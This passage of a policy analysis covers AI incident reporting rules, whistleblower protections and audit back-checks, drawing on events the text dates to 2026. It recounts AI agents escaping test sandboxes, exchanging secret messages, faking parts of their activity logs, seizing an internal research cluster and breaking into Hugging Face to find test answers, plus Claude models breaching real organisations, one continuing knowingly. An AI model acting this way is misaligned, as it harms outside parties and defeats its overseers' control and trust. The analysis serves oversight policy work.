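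The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, requires more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must update the report every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in press reports and research papers and give users a way to report them, which helps developers notice incidents.

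California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a company that a model has attacked can report it directly to the state. However, the Office of Emergency Services is required to review reports only if they come from developers.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation, deferred the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but left model providers' duties in force. The Act's separate rule on reporting serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, which include many credit-scoring models, so it will probably have little effect until the deferred provisions apply. The Act therefore gives the AI Office a way to learn about failures of frontier models, but does not yet give national authorities a way to learn about failures of banks' credit models.

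### Agents that escaped from tests

Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 tested these definitions. In May, OpenAI was training a model for internal research when agents began leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages. They also used the server to reach the internet, although OpenAI had blocked their access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down, but the managers who dealt with the failure did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its tests.

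By 8 July the agents had found another way out. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role in a statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

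Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed the problem about eight weeks before the company understood it. In a large firm, the first step of the chain has two parts, because the person who sees an odd event is rarely the one who decides whether to report it.

Anthropic did not notice its own incidents until it searched 141,006 of its test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the connection open. The two victims Anthropic had reached before publication had not detected the break-ins either.

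The six runs involved are about one in every 23,500 searched. This rate is far more useful to a supervisor than the number of incidents, because the supervisor can compare it with next year's even if Anthropic runs ten times as many tests.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This view has some support, since the models mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. But in one case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. A supervisor that used "loss of control" as a trigger would be asking the developer to classify that case, and the developer has an interest in how it is classified.

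### Why California's law did not apply

A California official told a state hearing in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the harm was far below the law's level for a catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

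The exclusion applies only to the fourth trigger, on deception, and covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure skill at hacking. According to an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the agents also left secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside a test for deception, and that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state evidently disagreed. If two careful readers can apply the definition to the year's best-known incident and reach opposite conclusions, it leaves too much to the judgment of the developer, which applies it first.

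OpenAI chose to publish its own account and to let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the groups' inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Voluntary reports can be detailed and still omit incidents from before the agreed start date.

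### The Commission's questions

The European Commission had more power to request information. In the autumn, its AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents both had provided voluntarily were insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) draws here on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

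On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

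The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face's servers, and it is unclear whether an accident counts as such testing.

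The Commission asked its questions about three months after both companies had told the public what happened. Its powers helped it learn more about the incidents, but did not help it learn of them first. It can also test models itself.

### What a duty for capability risks would cover

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal would require reports of conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and it drops the requirement that someone be hurt. Between 13 and 19 July, however, agents also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Because the proposal protects only third parties, a developer that kept its agents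 off the internet would not have to report a similar takeover.

A better rule would require a near-miss report whenever a model gets past a control that its developer relied on to contain it, regardless of who owns the computers. If such a rule had been in force in late May, and what OpenAI's staff saw had started a 15-day clock, the report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. California's office could not have inspected OpenAI's servers, so the report might have changed nothing. But somebody would at least have had to explain the agents' messages to a senior manager in order to file it.

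Internal use also needs a clearer rule. California's form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, but an incident must still involve harm or a particular kind of deception to be reportable. If a developer's coding agent switched off the monitoring on a company server and an engineer switched it back on an hour later, the form's question would not make that reportable.

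Discoveries in testing are harder to cover in an incident law, because there may be no incident. A developer might find that an unreleased model can write working attacks on hospital equipment. This is what a supervisor of frontier capability risk would most want to know, even though the model has obeyed its instructions and harmed nobody. Large developers in California must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but only every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A rule could instead require developers to notify the supervisor within days when a model first crosses a danger threshold in their own published safety framework. Developers might respond by raising their thresholds, so the supervisor would need some say in setting them.

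A wide definition would also bring in many trivial events, such as a model trying a blocked web address once. NHTSA handles a similar problem for self-driving cars by asking for prompt reports of serious crashes and monthly reports of most others. AI supervisors could ask for prompt reports when a model defeats a control, and for a monthly count of failed attempts along with the number of runs.

Defining which AI incidents firms must report will take time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law requiring firms to report cyber incidents, the United States still had not settled which ones they must report. A short list of concrete examples, with a duty to report anything similar, would be quicker to write than a definition covering every case, and the hospital studies suggest that people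 follow lists better.

### Making it worthwhile to report

Wider duties will do little if silence remains the cheaper choice. Let C be what a report costs the developer, including bad publicity, delayed tests and any penalty for the event itself. If the developer stays silent, the event comes out anyway with probability p, and the developer then pays C plus a fine F for not reporting. Reporting is cheaper when

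C < p(C + F), or F > C(1 − p)/p.

If one hidden event in ten comes out, reporting is the less expensive choice only when the fine is more than nine times the cost of reporting. California's maximum fine of $1 million would favour reporting only when it costs less than about $111,000, and pausing a large set of tests for a day may well cost more than that. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which would favour reporting at a cost of up to almost $67 million.

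The probability p may be low in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which clearly affect whether firms disclose incidents. OpenAI would have struggled to stay silent because its victim had already gone public. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins even though its victims had noticed nothing, but it did so nine days after a competitor had received the worst of the publicity.

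A supervisor can raise F, raise p by searching developers' test records, or lower C by promising not to fine firms that report promptly. The last option is closest to what aviation does. With more reports, supervisors could also pass on anonymous accounts of near misses, so that other developers would know what to search for. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had described its own.

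The objection to immunity is that it weakens deterrence, because a developer that can escape a fine by confessing has less reason to pay for secure test environments. This worry is more serious for AI than for aviation, because a careless pilot also endangers himself, whereas the damage from OpenAI's test fell partly on Hugging Face.

But fines deter carelessness only if the supervisor finds out about the carelessness. If 15% of events reach the supervisor, the other 85% already go unpunished unless they come to light some other way, so the supervisor gives up fewer fines by granting immunity than it seems. The supervisor can also copy aviation's limits and refuse immunity for deliberate violations, late reports and repeated failures. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet through the same server within days after it was rebuilt, and a second escape like that should not qualify for immunity.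 Immunity from fines also should not stop victims from suing or the supervisor from ordering the developer to fix its test environment.

These limits answer the objection better in California than in Europe. California would give up at most $1 million per violation, an amount that would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue. The Commission's penalties are large enough to change how a developer runs its tests, so it would do better to reduce the fine for developers that report promptly than to waive it.

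## Whistleblowers

A firm decides whether to file an incident report, but a whistleblower can go to a supervisor without the firm's agreement. In late May 2026, some OpenAI staff saw agents leaving one another messages. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the messages, but any of those employees could have told a supervisor if they had recognised the danger, known whom to contact and felt safe doing it.

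### From an insider to an investigation

Suppose one of the consumer lender's loan officers is uneasy about the chatbot. The officer will probably tell a manager first. If the manager does nothing, the officer has to find the right supervisor, which may be hard because a bank regulator, a data protection authority and an AI market surveillance authority could all have some jurisdiction over the case. Before demanding files or sending examiners, the supervisor has to decide whether the matter falls within its powers, judge whether it is plausible, and check it against evidence from other sources. The tip may prove nothing by itself, but examiners can use it to choose which files to open.

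The disclosure can fail at any of these steps. A confidentiality agreement may leave the officer unsure whether it is legal to speak even to a regulator, and anyone who depends on their salary will worry about being fired. Employees of AI developers often also own shares. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that releasing a model or raising the company's value can reward the whole staff, so an employee who delays a release may cost every colleague money. The tip may also reach an official who cannot judge it. Most officials could understand a claim that a lender lied about a chatbot, but far fewer could assess a claim that a developer made too few attempts to find a dangerous ability when it tested its model.

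Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate concealment, because somebody has to know about a thing in order to hide it. If k people know and each would independently tell a supervisor with probability s, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, a secret shared by five people has about a 10% chance of coming out, and one shared by fifty has about a 64% chance. If better whistleblower protection raised each person's chance to 4%, those figures would rise to 18% and 87%.

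When nobody knows about a problem, k is zero and so is the chance of a report, whatever legal protections or rewards whistleblowers have. Anthropic's staff did not know that its models had broken into real organisations until they searched old test runs, so before then nobody there could have tipped off a supervisor. The formula also overstates the chance of a report from a small group of colleagues, who have the same manager and a stake in the same share price and will tend to keep quiet together. Developers often restrict their most sensitive test results to a few people, sometimes for good security reasons, so k is smallest for the facts that a supervisor of frontier capability risk would most like to have.

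### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on the value of insiders comes from finance. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who exposed each one. A 2007 working version of the paper found that employees exposed 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, exposed 6%.

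Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets people who know of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Where employees had this option, they exposed roughly 40% of the frauds, compared with fewer than 20% elsewhere. The working paper found no increase in frivolous suits. Employees without the option to sue had little to gain, and Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that these employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing".

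These results carry over to AI only in part. The sample contains only frauds that came to light, and the same researchers later estimated that most never do. The industries where employees could sue also differ from the others in more than the reward, such as in how much they sell to the government. An alarming AI test result can also be harder to interpret than a false invoice, because the colleagues of the researcher who finds it may honestly read it another way.

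In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at individual whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that an AI whistleblower programme would work better with rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting, enough staff, and advice for people still deciding whether to report. These recommendations are sensible, but all thirty people studied did speak up, so the study can't show how many others would have done so with this help.

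### What the SEC pays for

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme. If whistleblowers' original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the law requires the SEC to award them between 10% and 30% of the money, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the year to September 2025, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, puts the previous year's awards at $255 million.

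The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By about August, however, it had paid more than $88 million to 25 people. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet, describes the average award as a historic low, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures of about $3.5 million a person, against $1.3 million the year before. Perhaps a few large awards conceal many small ones.

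These figures don't show how much wrongdoing the SEC would have missed without the tips. The ratio of awards to tips, about one to 560, is not a success rate, because cases take years and many of the 48 people must have come forward well before 2025. But potential whistleblowers also look at the totals, and rewards that fall by three-quarters in a year give them little reason to risk their careers.

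### False, mistaken and self-interested tips

Tips also take up the supervisor's time. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals from other bodies in fiscal 2025, almost 19% more than the year before, according to Orrick InfoBytes (2026).

If a supervisor receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are true and serious, a quick check that correctly sorts 90% of those and 90% of the rest will pass 45 true tips and 95 others. About two-thirds of the tips that pass will still be wrong or trivial. A second, independent check of the same quality would leave about 40 true tips and 10 others. These numbers are invented, but they show why a supervisor should not send examiners to a firm because of one plausible email, and why it should not be discouraged when most tips prove wrong or trivial.

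The SEC asks for information that is "specific, timely and credible". Specific facts help most, because an official can check a date or a file number without judging the informant's character. A loan officer who reports the firm's chatbot out of anger at a missed promotion may still be right about it. A reward gives people a selfish reason to report, but the supervisor pays it only after winning a case, and knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime.

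Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than lies in tips about AI. An engineer might see a frightening test result and never hear that a colleague traced it to a faulty test. The supervisor can ask what the engineer saw and what they inferred, who else was present, and where the developer keeps the record. It can then request that record along with a dozen similar ones, to avoid revealing who complained. This also helps the developer, since a mistaken tip should lead only to a review of a few documents, without halting a product.

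### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. The news site Vox exposed the agreements on 17 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

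In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements. They also objected to whistleblower laws that protect only people who report illegal acts, because most of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

In a complaint to the SEC that became public in July, anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any whistleblower award. SEC rules prohibit anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency, and they apply to private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms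 from its exit papers. It later published its internal policy on raising concerns.

OpenAI had made its main concessions before the complaint became public, so the press and OpenAI's own staff probably deserve more of the credit than the regulator. The episode revealed how OpenAI had discouraged people from talking, but nothing about what its models could do. A supervisor could have learned about the discouragement earlier by asking for a blank copy of the exit agreement. Every supervisor of a developer should make that request, since it takes almost no effort.

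### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

Fear of retaliation, like exit agreements, keeps people quiet. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove. Neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to speak up can tell whether this dismissal was retaliation.

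In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He was then due to testify to New York's city council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

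In his letter, Coxon warned about the race to build more powerful AI and the danger of losing control of it. Legislators can act on such a warning, but it gives a supervisor no file to request and no rule to enforce. The letter helped legislators more than a confidential tip could have, but it probably helped supervisors less.

The most important dispute for supervisors began around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni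 had worked with other companies on keeping the reasoning of AI models readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says a technical error gave access to an executive's email, and that Wang opened it but reported this within minutes.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) notes that two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent outside evaluator. Koch and his co-writers are not neutral, and OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing the same sensitive information. But it has published none, and the researchers fear that the dismissals will discourage discussion inside the company. If they are right, evaluators such as METR will learn less from the staff they interview, whatever OpenAI's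 reasons were.

None of the three claims to have been a whistleblower. They say they were doing their jobs, which is in some ways a weaker defence, because whistleblower laws protect disclosures to particular recipients and METR is not usually one of them. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to continue a pause on its models until there was independent oversight (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

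Employees have also gone to reporters anonymously. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The article concerns models in internal use, which supervisors see least. A supervisor can't question a reporter's anonymous source, but it could ask both developers for their latest assessments of their unreleased models and the names of any staff who dissented.

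### Whom the laws protect

Whistleblower protection in the United States is patchy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty federal statutes with whistleblower provisions, each limited to its own subject, and none covers AI safety in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, says that public employees generally have stronger protection than private-sector employees, although private companies build most of the models.

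| | California (SB 53) | New York (general labour law) | EU (Whistleblower Directive) | US bill (AI Whistleblower Protection Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors |
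| Subjects | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Outside recipients | State attorney general; federal authorities | Public bodies | AI Office and national authorities; the public in limited cases | Congress and the Justice Department, among others |
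| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force | Has covered AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Not law |

California's list of protected people is the narrowest of the four. An engineer who writes product code and notices that an agent has switched off its monitoring may not be covered, because managing such risks is not the engineer's job. California's general labour law protects any employee, but only for reporting a breach of the law. SB 53 also does not name the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, as a recipient of protected disclosures, so an employee who wants to correct a misleading report is safer going to the attorney general.

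The Californian law is strong in other respects. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any report they make. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This partly addresses the complaint that nobody can prove retaliation.

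The EU's AI Office launched its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to the developers it supervises. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The office's two complaint channels, by contrast, require complainants to give their names (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). Until 2 August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard for whistleblowers using the tool, because EU whistleblower law did not automatically cover breaches of the AI Act.

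Most people who build frontier models for American companies work in the United States. They can send the AI Office a tip, but if a San Francisco employer fires a researcher on a Californian contract, an EU directive will probably do little to help, so anonymity matters more for these workers than the directive does.

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would give workers who suffer retaliation their jobs back and double back pay. The Senate sent it to a committee, which had taken no further action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had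 approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

### Dangerous but lawful

If one of the OpenAI employees who saw the agents' messages in May had gone to California's attorney general, SB 53 would have protected them only if they had reasonable cause to believe there was either a breach of the statute or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. Even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, so an employee who had seen only odd messages would have struggled to argue that they were signs of a coming catastrophe.

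The EU's law has a similar but somewhat smaller gap. It covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as well as acts that break it, and the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risk. An employee could argue that ignoring the messages defeated the purpose of that requirement. New York's law would fit best, because it requires only that the employee reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, but it would help few of OpenAI's staff in San Francisco.

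SB 53 narrows the gap by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer has promised to stop tests whenever an agent escapes but continues them anyway, an employee can report a breach of the law. But a developer with a vague framework breaks fewer promises, so its employees have less that they can safely report.

### What better protection would look like

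The proposed federal standard, a "substantial and specific" danger, would close much of this gap, but reformers disagree about whether it is broad enough. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about the risks. It describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues reply, in effect, that government employees have relied on the existing phrase for decades without courts requiring that a catastrophe happen first, and that the bill already requires only a reasonable belief.

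The existing phrase seems better. The word "specific" separates an employee who has seen agents escape from one who thinks nobody should build powerful AI. The second employee may be right, but if the law protected every disclosure made on that ground, developers could keep very few secrets. Courts should judge "substantial" by how bad the harm could be as well as how likely it is, so that a 1% chance of a major disaster counts.

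Contractors also need whistleblower protection. A misconfiguration at an outside testing company let Anthropic's models reach the internet, and someone at that company might have been the first to notice. A contractor that complains can lose all its business with a developer, which may be a stronger deterrent than the threat of dismissal is for an employee. Congress set a precedent by extending protection to people who work for government contractors, first as a pilot in 2013 and permanently from 2016.

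Developers can fairly object to all of this because their files contain trade secrets and may also contain working cyberattacks, details of dangerous biology, and information that would help a thief steal a model's weights. An employee who copies such files to a personal laptop creates a danger even with good intentions. Federal law already lets people give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it too leaves out dangers that break no law.

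Confidentiality agreements could settle most of this by forbidding disclosure to the press and competitors while stating plainly that staff may speak to a supervisor. Staff who deal with evaluators such as METR would need written terms on what they may share, which might have prevented the dispute over Korbak. A whistleblower seldom has to take any material from the firm, because the name and date of a test are enough if the supervisor can then demand the record. The AI Office can demand such records, but California's Office of Emergency Services cannot.

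Some facts are too sensitive even for an encrypted web form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that employees visit a secure building and all stay equally long so that nobody stands out. This would be unworkable for a company with 100,000 employees, and if only the relevant staff go, the company may misstate who they are. Such visits look feasible for the few hundred people who test a frontier model. Classified facts, such as the results of weapons tests run with a government, need to go to a named official with the right clearance, because an employee who typed them into a public form could be committing a crime.

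The SEC's rewards would be hard to copy for AI. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, and the SEC itself pays awards only when the total exceeds $1 million, which a single California violation could not. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. If a tip has a one-in-ten chance of producing a fine, and the whistleblower gets 30% of it, the fine has to exceed about $67 million before the expected award covers a loss of that size. European fines could be that large, but the AI Office pays no rewards. Someone who reports a lawful danger would also get nothing from a share of fines, because there would be no fine. Paying for legal advice and replacing lost earnings would help whistleblowers whether or not the danger was lawful, and would give them less reason to exaggerate than rewards do.

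Supervisors would also have to employ people who can understand the tips. The AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). If an OpenAI employee had written to it in late May, feedback would ordinarily have been due in late August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face. The office can act sooner, but it would need an engineer on duty who could read about agents leaving one another messages and recognize that the report was urgent.

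## How far firms' reports fall short when someone checks

To find out how wrong a report is, someone has to measure the same thing again without relying on whoever wrote it. Researchers call this a back-check. Supervisors have rarely back-checked what firms tell them about AI, so the best evidence on how inaccurate reports can be, and on how to make them more accurate, comes from Indian factories.

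### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a pollution audit every year. An auditor visits three times, samples the water and air leaving the plant, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the bill. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one honestly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

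Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. At about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat fee that covered the cost of the work. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this might happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

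Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the ordinary rules, where auditors did not expect it.

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
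| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

For airborne particles, auditors under the ordinary rules reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but only 41% of back-checks found the plant within it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but real emissions were not clustered in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one within the limit but not low enough to look suspicious.

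Some of the gap may instead have arisen because a few plants ran their filters only for the auditor, since plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-check would happen. That can't explain why the gap shrank under the new rules, because those plants also knew the date of the audit. Better auditors can't explain it either, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules.

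The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave only the worst polluters much to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

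Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every plant under the new rules got it at the same time. Two years is also too short to show whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit under either set of rules, a problem that better auditors don't fix.

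### What carries over to AI audits

An AI auditor that a firm chooses and pays has almost the same conflict of interest, because it wants the firm to hire it again. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party directly hired the auditor.

Gujarat's approach to measurement is harder to apply to AI. Its auditors and back-checkers sampled the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, so a large difference between their readings was hard to excuse. AI audits have fewer settled methods. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results, and a supervisor that paid them for accuracy would first have to define what they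 were measuring.

A technician who gets through the factory gate can sample the chimney, but a back-checker can't test a model unless the firm, or often its vendor, provides access to it. Even then, the firm could provide a different version from the one it uses.

AI is easier to check than pollution in one respect, because a back-checker can repeat the audit on the same system. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so even a perfect auditor's reading would not match one taken ten days later. A firm can keep an exact copy of a model, its settings and the test data. If the consumer lender's auditor reported that the credit model accepted 52% of Black applicants in a set of old applications, a second auditor running the same model on the same applications should also get 52%.

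The reduction in pollution depended on a regulator that was already closing factories. More accurate AI audits will probably change firms' behaviour only if supervisors act on bad results.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any software that substantially helps them decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under what is called the four-fifths rule. The city's law requires employers to publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software, but it sets no minimum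 ratio.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these may turn out not to be violations.

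This second review tested the supervisor more than the companies, because both reviewers could see what the companies had published. The department had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the city's own technology office. A supervisor can therefore have evidence of a problem and still miss it, as NHTSA did with Cruise's video.

The comptroller's staff also tested the complaint process by calling the city's helpline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, so it could infer very little about employers from a lack of complaints. It has since agreed to fix the call routing and, where appropriate, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools.

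### Employers that posted nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a broader search. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked through the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

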